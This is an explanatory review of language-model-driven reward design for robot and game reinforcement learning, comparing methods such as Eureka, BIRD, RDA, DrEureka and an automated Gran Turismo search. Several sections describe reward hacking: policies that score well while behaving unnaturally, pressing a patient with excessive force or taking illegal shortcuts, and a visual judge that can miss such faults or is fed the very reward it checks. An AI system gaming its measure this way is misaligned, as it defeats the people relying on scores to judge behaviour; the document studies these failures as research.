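*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces the benchmark BIRD, which includes a record of a single Eureka round. The task was to make a simulated robot arm press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the code checks. After a million steps of training on each, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward, whose components included reaching, pressing and centring. It sent the model a record of how the components' values had changed during training, and the model then revised the reward.

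All eight candidates came from the same prompt, so much of the spread was luck. An engineer who writes one reward at a time might have started with the useless one and spent several rounds repairing it. If 5% of candidates are good enough, a batch of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 80 has a 98% chance. An automated loop can therefore make a lot of progress just by sampling more candidates, even if the feedback doesn't improve them.

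### Variants that change a step

Eureka discards every candidate except the winner. REvolve instead keeps several populations of rewards, called islands. The language model changes one parent reward or combines two from the same island, and higher-scoring parents are more likely to be chosen. A new reward joins the island only if its score is at least the island's average. REvolve originally based these scores on people's preferences between videos, but BIRD uses an automated version that relies on the benchmark's score.

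RF-Agent arranges candidate rewards in a tree, where each reward branches off from the one it revises. A search rule directs most new attempts to branches that have scored well and some to neglected ones. Some revisions change only the weights, while others change the structure or borrow from another high-scoring reward.

Chang and colleagues gave the language model three sets of instructions. As an "Explorer" it proposes unusual rewards, as a "Guardian" it makes cautious improvements to the best reward so far, and as an "Evolver" it combines two good ones. All three draw on a pool of the five best rewards from any round. Early rounds use mostly the Explorer, and the last round uses only the Guardian and the Evolver. In a task where a robot hand turns an object, the Explorer's rewards scored 4.9 on average, the Guardian's 18.8 and the Evolver's 17.7. In one two-handed lifting task, the whole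 first batch scored zero, but the system later found a working reward.

Other variants reduce training, the step that uses the most compute. CARD writes one reward per round and, before training, checks whether that reward ranks stored successful attempts above failed ones. If it does not, CARD skips the training. This check resembles the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, but its examples come from earlier rounds, and it uses records of success instead of a person's judgement.

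In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) designed rewards for a robot that has to cross a crowd. They started with eight candidate rewards and revised them for ten generations without training any policies. Instead, a program replayed recorded journeys and checked whether each reward ranked them in the same order as simple rules about success, progress and collisions. The candidates then went through 16 rounds with small, briefly trained policies and three rounds with full training.

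| Reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| EvoNav, no training | 90.1% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| EvoNav, small policies added | 92.9% | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| EvoNav, all stages | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

These results come from a simulation in which people have varying speeds and changing goals. Most of EvoNav's gain in successful journeys came before any full training. Eureka's reward did worse than the hand-written one, both in this simulation and in an easier one with more predictable people.

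EvoNav's robot also spent a larger share of its time in places where people were about to walk. That share rose from 4.2% with the hand-written reward to 7.7%, and from 3.1% to 8.9% in the easier version. The rules that screened the first candidates did not cover such intrusions.

A search in simulation may also find rewards that do not work on hardware. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a policy trained on one of Eureka's rewards did not move a real four-legged Go1 robot forward. The search had not randomised the physics or included an instruction about safety. A successor, DrEureka, asks the language model for rewards that encourage stable, smooth motion. It then finds how far each physical property can vary before the policy fails, has the model choose ranges for randomising these properties in training, and compares the resulting policies on the real robot.

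### Six methods under the same conditions

The published tests of these systems used different language models, tasks and training budgets, so their scores give little evidence of which method is best. BIRD describes 14 methods as settings of one shared program, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses BIRD to compare Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, CARD, R\* and RDA. R\* extends Eureka by recombining reward components and refitting their numerical values. RDA replaces the task metric with a vision-language model (VLM) that rates images of the trained agent.

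The comparison covers 21 simulated tasks, from pressing buttons to feeding a person. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates and trained 40 policies, except that CARD trained only four. The researchers repeated every search five or ten times.

REvolve did best overall, and only RDA beat it on the two humanoid tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat another by a clear margin. CARD did worse, but by less than the researchers expected given that it had a tenth of the training.

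They then tested 30 individual design choices by adding each to Eureka, RDA or CARD, wherever it applied, on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- testing the version of a policy that had the highest return under its own reward, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking candidates by task success
- keeping four turns of the conversation in the prompt

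With 30 tests at 95% confidence, about one choice could look helpful by chance. The other 26 choices included several that designers had considered important, such as showing the model the environment's source code, giving it tips on reward engineering, and keeping a population of 16 candidates.

Feedback on individual components also showed no clear benefit, although removing it had reduced Eureka's performance by 28.6% in the original experiments. Claude Opus 5 is a much stronger model than GPT-4 and may need this feedback less, but the BIRD experiments did not vary the model. The tasks also differed, and five repetitions per task may have been too few to detect a modest effect.

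The researchers next looked for a better combination. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations on four of the harder robot-arm tasks and called the last one ERA-U. It adds five changes:

- The model describes its design before writing the code.
- The search tests the version of each policy with the highest return under its own reward.
- The VLM judge gives a continuous score twice.
- The judge also sees numerical data about the agent's state.
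- A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher.

ERA-U's success rate on these four tasks was 21 percentage points higher than RDA's, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 32. The configuration two steps before it led RDA by only one point, with about a third of the training. The final increase therefore coincides with both a change of method and a much larger training budget. A second recipe, ERA-S, differs from ERA-U only in ranking candidates by the reference reward instead of the judge's ratings.

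In a comparison of all the methods' runs on all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. The order stayed the same when the researchers excluded the tasks they had used in development. Still, one of the older methods had the highest average on seven of the tasks. The researchers expect further search to outperform ERA-S and ERA-U easily, and present the two as evidence that a few simple choices can achieve a lot.

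### More rounds or more candidates

In BIRD's comparison, most methods gained less from later rounds than from early ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* attributes this to the form of the rewards. Most are weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mainly adjusts the weights instead of changing the structure.

The researchers also measured how far each round's best reward was from the human-written reference reward, ignoring differences that potential-based shaping could produce. On this scale, 0 means that two rewards have the same optimal policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On the ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards written by Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference. Across four methods and ten tasks, the distance fell significantly over the rounds in one case and rose in ten. It was also almost unrelated to the trained agents'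 scores. The methods evidently found rewards that trained better policies without getting closer to the reference.

A related experiment tested whether multiple rounds are needed. With a budget of 16 candidates, Eureka did about equally well on seven of the ten robot-arm tasks however it split the candidates into rounds. On the other three, a single round of 16 did worst, so feedback helped there. With 80 candidates, a single round without feedback did as well as five rounds of 16. Success was one percentage point higher with the single round, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

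Chang and colleagues found a stronger effect of rounds when they varied both numbers. The ant in the table is a simulated four-legged robot, and the hand has to turn an object to a series of targets.

| Rounds | Candidates per round | Total | Ant's speed score | Targets reached by hand | Pen cap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 4.8 | 16.6 | 39% |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 6.1 | 19.1 | 60% |
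| 5 | 8 | 40 | 6.6 | 20.9 | 75% |
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 5.8 | 20.6 | 65% |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 7.3 | 23.4 | 90% |
| 7 | 16 | 112 | 7.7 | 24.1 | 92% |
| 5 | 24 | 120 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 95% |

Forty candidates over five rounds beat 48 over three rounds on every task. At the largest budgets, the number of rounds made little difference. Part of the advantage may be specific to this system, because its three roles are used only from the second round on. The system also used a different language model from BIRD's.

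Both experiments returned the best reward from the whole search, so results should improve with a larger search budget even if revisions are no better than fresh attempts. A person who keeps only the latest patched reward may end up with one that is worse than an earlier version.

In all these systems, someone sets the number of rounds in advance. Eureka stops after the fifth round, however good or bad the reward is. Chang and colleagues list finding a principled stopping rule as an open problem.

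### Coding agents that manage the experiments

Eureka only edits the reward, so a person still has to build the simulation and fix whatever breaks. In 2026, researchers began giving this work to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and read the output.

Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, had Claude train a simulated four-legged robot to walk over rough ground at a commanded speed. They set the general direction, and Claude edited the rewards, started and stopped training runs on four GPUs and decided what to try next. The project included 14 rounds and more than 70 experiments.

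Many of the early problems were unrelated to the reward. The simulator kept freezing, and Claude tried several explanations before it traced the problem to terrain with boxes and stairs. It switched to smoother ground, which allowed longer runs but made the task easier. Claude then copied four reward terms from openly available code. Its first penalties were so large that the robot collapsed immediately, so Claude reduced them.

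The error in the robot's speed fell from 0.38 in the third round to 0.29 in the eighth and 0.263 in the twelfth. The last two rounds brought no improvement, and the project then ended. Few of the hand-run projects in earlier sections have such a clear documented reason for stopping. However, most of these experiments varied weights in the same reward, so the lack of improvement shows only that nearby settings were no better.

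One experiment in the thirteenth round raised the weights for following the commanded speed by 14%. The total reward rose from 153 to 174, but the error in following that speed grew from 0.263 to 0.282. Almost all of the increase in reward came from the larger weights alone. An agent that compared total rewards would have picked the worse policy.

HARBOR uses separate agents to install the simulator, build the task, write the reward and tune the algorithm. Each stage has to pass automatic checks before the next begins. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared HARBOR's rewards with those of Eureka and REvolve, giving all three systems the same language model and the same amount of time.

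| Task | HARBOR | Eureka | REvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| Put an object in a drawer | 94% | 0% | 36% |
| Lift a box with two arms | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Grasp with a robot hand | 97% | 94% | 96% |

Li and colleagues give two reasons for the large gaps. Feedback on the robot's behaviour let HARBOR and REvolve detect that the robot was not lifting the object high enough and was hitting the drawer, while Eureka did not detect either problem. HARBOR also had written advice from people, which helped it build a reward for stacking in stages. The comparison therefore measures the effects of human knowledge as well as those of the search method.

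In a separate test on a simple pushing task, HARBOR produced a working reward in nine of ten attempts with its stored advice, templates and reference material, but in only two of ten without them. On real robots, the policies from the best simulator succeeded in 50–90% of trials. A person still had to connect the robot and provide feedback.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works directly on real robots and keeps the reward fixed. Coding agents first write a program that recognises success, using a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, along with corrections from people. For threading a cable tie, the program checks two camera views, because a single view could make it look as if the strap had gone through when it hadn't. The agents cannot change this program later. They improve the policy by rewriting the training code, choosing a different learning method or adding hand-written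 control rules.

The agents had to insert a pin 50 times in a row, with up to eight tries each time. One robot took more than an hour and a half to reach near-perfect success, and eight robots working in parallel took about 40 minutes. All three coding agents tested learned to push a block into place in simulation, but two of them failed on the real robot.

### Rewards tried, computing power and human time

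Automated loops try far more rewards than people do. The table compares automated searches on a single task with the one-hour session that Booth and colleagues gave each participant.

| Loop | Rewards tried | Time and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues' participants | 4.1 on average | One hour of a person's time |
| Eureka, five searches | Up to 400 | Less than five days on eight A100 GPUs |
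| BIRD, robot-arm task | 40 | About 5 hours on eight virtual processors |
| BIRD, humanoid task | 40 | About 24 hours on one H200 GPU |

The BIRD times are averages calculated from the totals in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. The language model adds relatively little work, about 1.5 million tokens per search. Li and colleagues estimate that HARBOR's pushing task takes $71 in model costs and 44 minutes in total, including installation and tuning.

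Such searches are practical only where training is fast. Each run with the four-part Pokémon reward took 72 hours. At that rate, testing 80 candidates, the number in one Eureka search, would take a single machine 240 days. Screening rewards before training would help most in slow tasks like this, but only if the checks reject some candidates. While developing ERA-U, the BIRD researchers checked whether each of about 600 candidates gave a skilled policy more reward than a random one. Every candidate passed, and they dropped the check.

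None of these studies measured how much human time automation saves. Khandelwal and Gupta had no comparison group of engineers working on the same problem. A person no longer has to write each revision or watch each training run, but someone still has to describe the task and provide the measure used to pick the best candidate. In BIRD, the supervised methods ranked candidates by a human-written reference reward on every task that lacked a built-in success signal. The language model was not given that reward on those tasks, but the search still depended on it.

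## Whether automated loops remove exploits

An automated loop removes only the exploits that lower the measure it uses to pick the best candidate. If a reward leads to behaviour that lowers this measure, the search drops the reward, and nobody has to diagnose the fault. If the behaviour raises the measure or leaves it unchanged, the search may keep the reward and build the next round on it. The engineer therefore still has to specify everything that matters, but in the task metric, the task description or the instructions to a VLM judge rather than in the reward.

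A larger search is more likely to exploit a flawed measure. If 5% of candidate rewards produce an unwanted behaviour that scores higher than the intended one, someone who tries four rewards has a 19% chance of including at least one such reward, and may notice the behaviour. A search over 40 candidates has an 87% chance, and if it includes one, it will return an exploit because it selects the highest scorer.

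### What two people saw in the videos

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked whether policies with high scores also behave as designers wanted. Two of its authors watched 257 clips of policies from automated searches on 22 tasks. They used five-point scales to rate how fully each policy completed its task and how natural it looked, without knowing which method had produced the clip.

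The table compares their completion ratings with the environment's score for the same episode, both rescaled to 0 to 1. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's.

| Tasks | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies (MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
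| Robot caring for a patient (Assistax) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| All | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The two lowest correlations have opposite causes. In the care tasks, the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target, so the raters were too generous. With the humanoid, the raters could see that the robot was not walking or crawling, but it still earned reward for its posture and forward motion.

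Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To test whether this was a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies. The reference reward multiplies scores for posture, speed and low effort, none of which requires the robot to take alternate steps or face the way it is going. A designer could run the same test on any reward before training by scripting a few absurd behaviours and calculating their returns.

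One policy for scratching a patient's itch also earned at least 75% of the reference reward. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a second Assistax reward, based on human preferences, but none of the searches used that reward to rank candidates. Someone watching the video might also have missed the problem, since force is hard to see.

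The study is small, and its humanoid results come from just two tasks. Both raters knew the study's purpose, and they overlapped on only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. Still, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoid were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all 73, so other people would probably agree that it was not walking properly. Such cases were less common across the whole sample, where the raters gave 75 clips a high completion rating and 11 of these (15%) a low naturalness rating. This percentage does not estimate how often automated design goes wrong, because the researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores.

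The study also does not show that automation causes more exploits than manual design. All the clips came from automated searches, so it had no policies trained on hand-written rewards for comparison. People wrote the humanoid's reference reward, and a policy trained directly on it could well have flailed in the same way.

### Comments from a person

Eureka's automatic feedback consists of training statistics, which cannot reveal a fault that the task metric misses. Ma and colleagues therefore tried a version in which a person describes the agent's behaviour and says what should change, and the language model then revises the reward.

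Researchers used written comments alone to teach a simulated humanoid to run, then showed 20 people two videos in random order, one of this policy and one of a policy trained on the best reward from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the policy shaped by comments, which ran slightly slower but had a safer and more stable gait. A search that ranked candidates by speed, the task metric, would have chosen the other policy.

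In this version, a person has to notice the exploit. They can object to anything visible in the video without knowing which part of the reward caused it, but they can miss excessive forces or behaviour that occurs only in episodes they do not watch. They also have to watch and comment in every round, so automation saves less time. The experiment covered one task, and the difference was mainly in style, so it does not show how well comments remove exploits that are harder to spot.

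### A safety instruction

An engineer can also name likely problems before the search begins. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DrEureka* that a policy for a physical robot can often score higher in simulation by over-exerting the motors or moving unnaturally, so a search that ranks candidates by simulated score tends to favour rewards that don't penalise this behaviour. DrEureka puts safety requirements in the task description and has the language model balance them against the rest of the reward, instead of having someone add a penalty afterwards and choose its weight.

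For the four-legged robot Go1, the description without the safety instruction included only the goal of running forward at exactly 2 metres per second. The full version added instructions to stay steady, keep the torso level and near a height of 0.34 metres, move the legs smoothly, and avoid the joint limits.

The researchers tested the policies on a real robot and a five-metre track. The table also shows how they varied the simulator's physics during training.

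| Reward | Physics during training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Varied within hand-chosen ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka, no safety instruction | Fixed | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka, with safety instruction | Fixed | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka, with safety instruction | Varied within hand-chosen ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka, with safety instruction | Varied within ranges the model chose from tested limits | 1.66 | 4.64 |
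| DrEureka, with safety instruction | Varied within ranges the model chose without tested limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The failure of Eureka's reward on a real Go1 could have come from the missing safety instruction, the fixed physics or both. In the third row, the physics was still fixed, but a reward written with the safety instruction got the robot moving at 1.21 metres per second. The two rewards came from separate searches, so luck may explain some of the difference, but the instruction probably explains more of it. Varying the physics within suitable ranges then raised the average speed to 1.66 metres per second.

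The last row shows that safety terms in the reward are not enough to make policies safe. The reward was the same as in the three rows above, but 15 of the 16 policies were jerky and dangerous, and many immediately triggered the cut-out that protects the robot's motors. The language model had chosen how much to vary the physics without first being told which values an earlier policy could handle.

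With DrEureka, whoever writes the prompt has to foresee the exploits, and the prompt can end up containing some of the reward design. For a robot hand that turns a cube, the prompt included a suggested speed of about 0.25 radians per second because the simulator sometimes reported extreme speeds. For a Go1 that balances on a yoga ball, it included a recommended scale near 0.00001 for any penalty on motor torque. A person had worked out both numbers and put them in the prompt instead of the code.

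Any problem the author did not foresee has to be found by testing on the robot. Ma and colleagues could not reliably pick the best of the 16 policies in simulation, so they tested all of them on the hardware. A five-metre run can reveal a violent gait, but gradual wear would take longer to appear.

### A model that watches the agent

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, which uses a VLM, GPT-5, to judge the trained behaviour. The model splits the task description into subtasks and writes candidate rewards with a component for each subtask. After training, it receives frames from recorded episodes and the values of the reward components. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and describes any unintended behaviour. RDA keeps the candidate with the highest average score, and the model then revises the reward and, if necessary, one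 of the subtasks.

In one task, a humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a destination while keeping contact. An early policy leaned its torso against the package and pushed it that way. The package reached its destination, so the success rate gave no reason to change anything. The judge noticed that the hands made only weak contact and gave that subtask 0.5. The model then rewrote the subtask to require both palms on the package, and changed the reward for pushing:

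$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{push}} \times \min(c_{\text{left}},\, c_{\text{right}})$$

Here c is each hand's contact score, between 0 and 1. If either score is zero, pushing earns no reward, however fast the package moves.

RDA's success rate reached 100% within the first two rounds. Its alignment score, which measures how well the behaviour matches the instruction, was 0.30 at first and rose to 0.68 in later rounds. Eureka's policy, which threw the package, scored 0.28 on alignment. A search ranked by success would have had nothing to improve after the second round, but RDA kept revising because its judge still detected a fault.

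The patch itself has a gap. The program does not measure contact directly. It calculates c mainly from the hand's distance d in metres to the centre of the package's rear face, roughly as

$$c \approx e^{-5d}$$

A hand hovering 10 centimetres behind the centre therefore scores about 0.6, while a palm resting on the package 20 centimetres to one side scores less than 0.4. A humanoid could hold its hands near the package and keep pushing with its torso. The judge might detect this in the frames, but it would also receive high contact scores, because its evidence includes the values of the reward it is supposed to check. Lee and colleagues report that the final policy did push as instructed.

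Across four humanoid tasks, average alignment was 0.70 with RDA and 0.47 with Eureka. RDA's success rate was 0.42, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it was lower than Eureka's on some tasks. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the judge had less to correct because alignment was already 0.87 with Eureka. With RDA, it was 0.95.

GPT-4.1 scored each video for alignment from 1 to 5, with no human raters. Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one in the loop to reduce bias, but the two may still overlook the same things. The scale is also unclear. Lee and colleagues say they divided the ratings by five, which cannot give less than 0.2, yet they report 0.08 for the hand-written reward on the package task.

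A further experiment on the package task and a charger-plugging task measured what each part of RDA contributes. Starting each policy from the previous round's best one raised Eureka's alignment only from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the judge's analysis raised alignment to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Splitting the task into subtasks raised success to 1.0 but barely changed alignment. The judge also needed enough candidates to choose from. With one candidate per round instead of eight, the full system's alignment was 0.46 and its success rate was 0.20.

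### What a VLM judge can miss

RDA's judge is given 20 frames at a time. If they cover a full humanoid episode of 500 steps, it gets one step in 25, so it can miss a brief kick or a moment of excessive force. More frames would make the kick easier to catch, but the force would still be hard to see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving the judge any measurements that the task depends on, such as speed for a running task.

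The same paper compared the completion ratings of a VLM judge, Claude Opus 5, with the environments' scores. On low-scoring policies, the judge was about as close to the scores as the human raters were. On high-scoring ones, its average deviation was about 0.42, while the raters' stayed near 0.23. A deviation is not always an error, since the humanoid's score was misleading. But if the judge is less accurate with good policies, its rankings become less useful as the search finds better policies, which may limit how good the final policy can be.

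The judge had also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers discovered only when people inspected the clips. They filmed those episodes again from a better angle. They also found inaccurate task descriptions. A search would optimise as if a bad camera angle or a wrong description were part of the task. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found, in models trained to answer questions about images, that unreliable visual verification can be actively harmful.

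A person could review some of the judge's verdicts, but it is hard to know which ones. Even the human raters' confidence was a poor guide. Their ratings deviated from the environments' scores by an average of about 0.19 when their confidence was high, 0.32 when it was medium, and 0.27 when it was low. These differences are within the margin of error, so they offer little support for checking only the cases in which a rater feels unsure.

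### Racing with a judge and a critic

Experts tuned the reward for Gran Turismo Sophy by hand. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to replace that work with a search that used no task metric. They described the task as winning races while obeying the standard rules and showing good sportsmanship.

In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards and the system trained agents on five of them. A VLM judge compared the agents in pairs, using video and data on the cars' movements, and the system ranked the agents by these comparisons. One of the researchers then watched the top-ranked agent and commented on it, and the language model revised the reward.

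They ran this search ten times, along with two simpler versions. One trained one reward per round but kept the human comments. The other trained five rewards but replaced the comments with a language model's description of the agent's behaviour. For the final test, they disqualified any agent that spent more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five Sophy agents.

| Rewards trained per round | Comments | Agents within the limits | Agents with a better average finish than Sophy |
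|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 1 | Person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 5 | Language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The researchers limited time off the track because some agents had gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, which a measure based only on finishing position and collisions would have rewarded. They had avoided writing a task metric for the search, but they still had to write one for the final test and close this loophole in it.

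When choosing between agents, the judge agreed with people who knew the game 74% of the time, close to the 79% rate at which those people agreed with one another. Its agreement fell to 71% with movement data alone and to 63% with video alone, so it relied mostly on the data, whereas people managed with just the video.

Choosing the better of two agents doesn't tell the language model what is wrong with the winner. In the version without human comments, rewards tended to get worse over the rounds, and most final agents exceeded the limits. But the researchers had told the language model that replaced the person to describe the agent objectively and not to call any behaviour good or bad, a restriction the person didn't have. So neutral descriptions were a poor substitute for criticism, but a model allowed to criticise might have done better.

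The judge and the person could also miss different exploits. The judge saw only the first lap or the first three minutes of races that lasted 10 to 30 minutes, so it would have missed a shortcut that an agent took only on a later lap. The person commented only on the winner. Both saw agents trained for 300 epochs, but the final agents trained for 1,500. An exploit that took more than 300 epochs to learn would therefore have appeared only in the final test, after the search had ended.

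The system also used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to choose which five of the ten rewards to train. The coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict the judge's later preferences clearly better than chance, but a whole search produced only 40, so this step probably contributed little to the results.

### Discarding rewards instead of repairing them

Automated search has a clear advantage over manual patching when a repair creates a new exploit, because a search that trains many candidates can often discard the faulty reward and keep one that did not lead to the exploit. Restarts also help, because revisions that go wrong in one of Eureka's five searches need not affect the others.

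The Gran Turismo results suggest that this makes each human comment more useful. A person commented once per round in both versions, but all ten final agents stayed within the limits when the system trained five rewards per round, compared with eight of ten when it trained one. With only ten searches of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance. The system also needed only one search for each of two new driving styles, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible, to produce an agent that people judged was doing what they had asked.

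Automated revision also makes it easier to act on a complaint. Told to "use both hands", a language model can find the relevant part of the reward and change it, as it did with the package. A person has to recognise the problem but does not have to work out the new formula. This could remove many exploits quickly, if someone or something notices them.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* offers the less hopeful hypothesis that the gap between high scores and natural behaviour will widen as the language models that design rewards become stronger, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The reasoning is that a stronger designer will find more ways to raise whatever score it receives. Pan and colleagues observed something similar when they gave agents larger networks and flawed rewards, but in their experiments the agent became more capable, not the reward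 designer.

The hypothesis remains untested. The BIRD experiments used the same model to write all the rewards, so they don't show what a stronger model would do. The package task fits the exception, since alignment kept rising after success reached its maximum, but the judge in that task scored how the robot pushed as well as whether the package arrived. A direct test would be to give weaker and stronger models the same task metric and number of candidates, then ask people to rate the resulting behaviour without knowing which model designed each reward.
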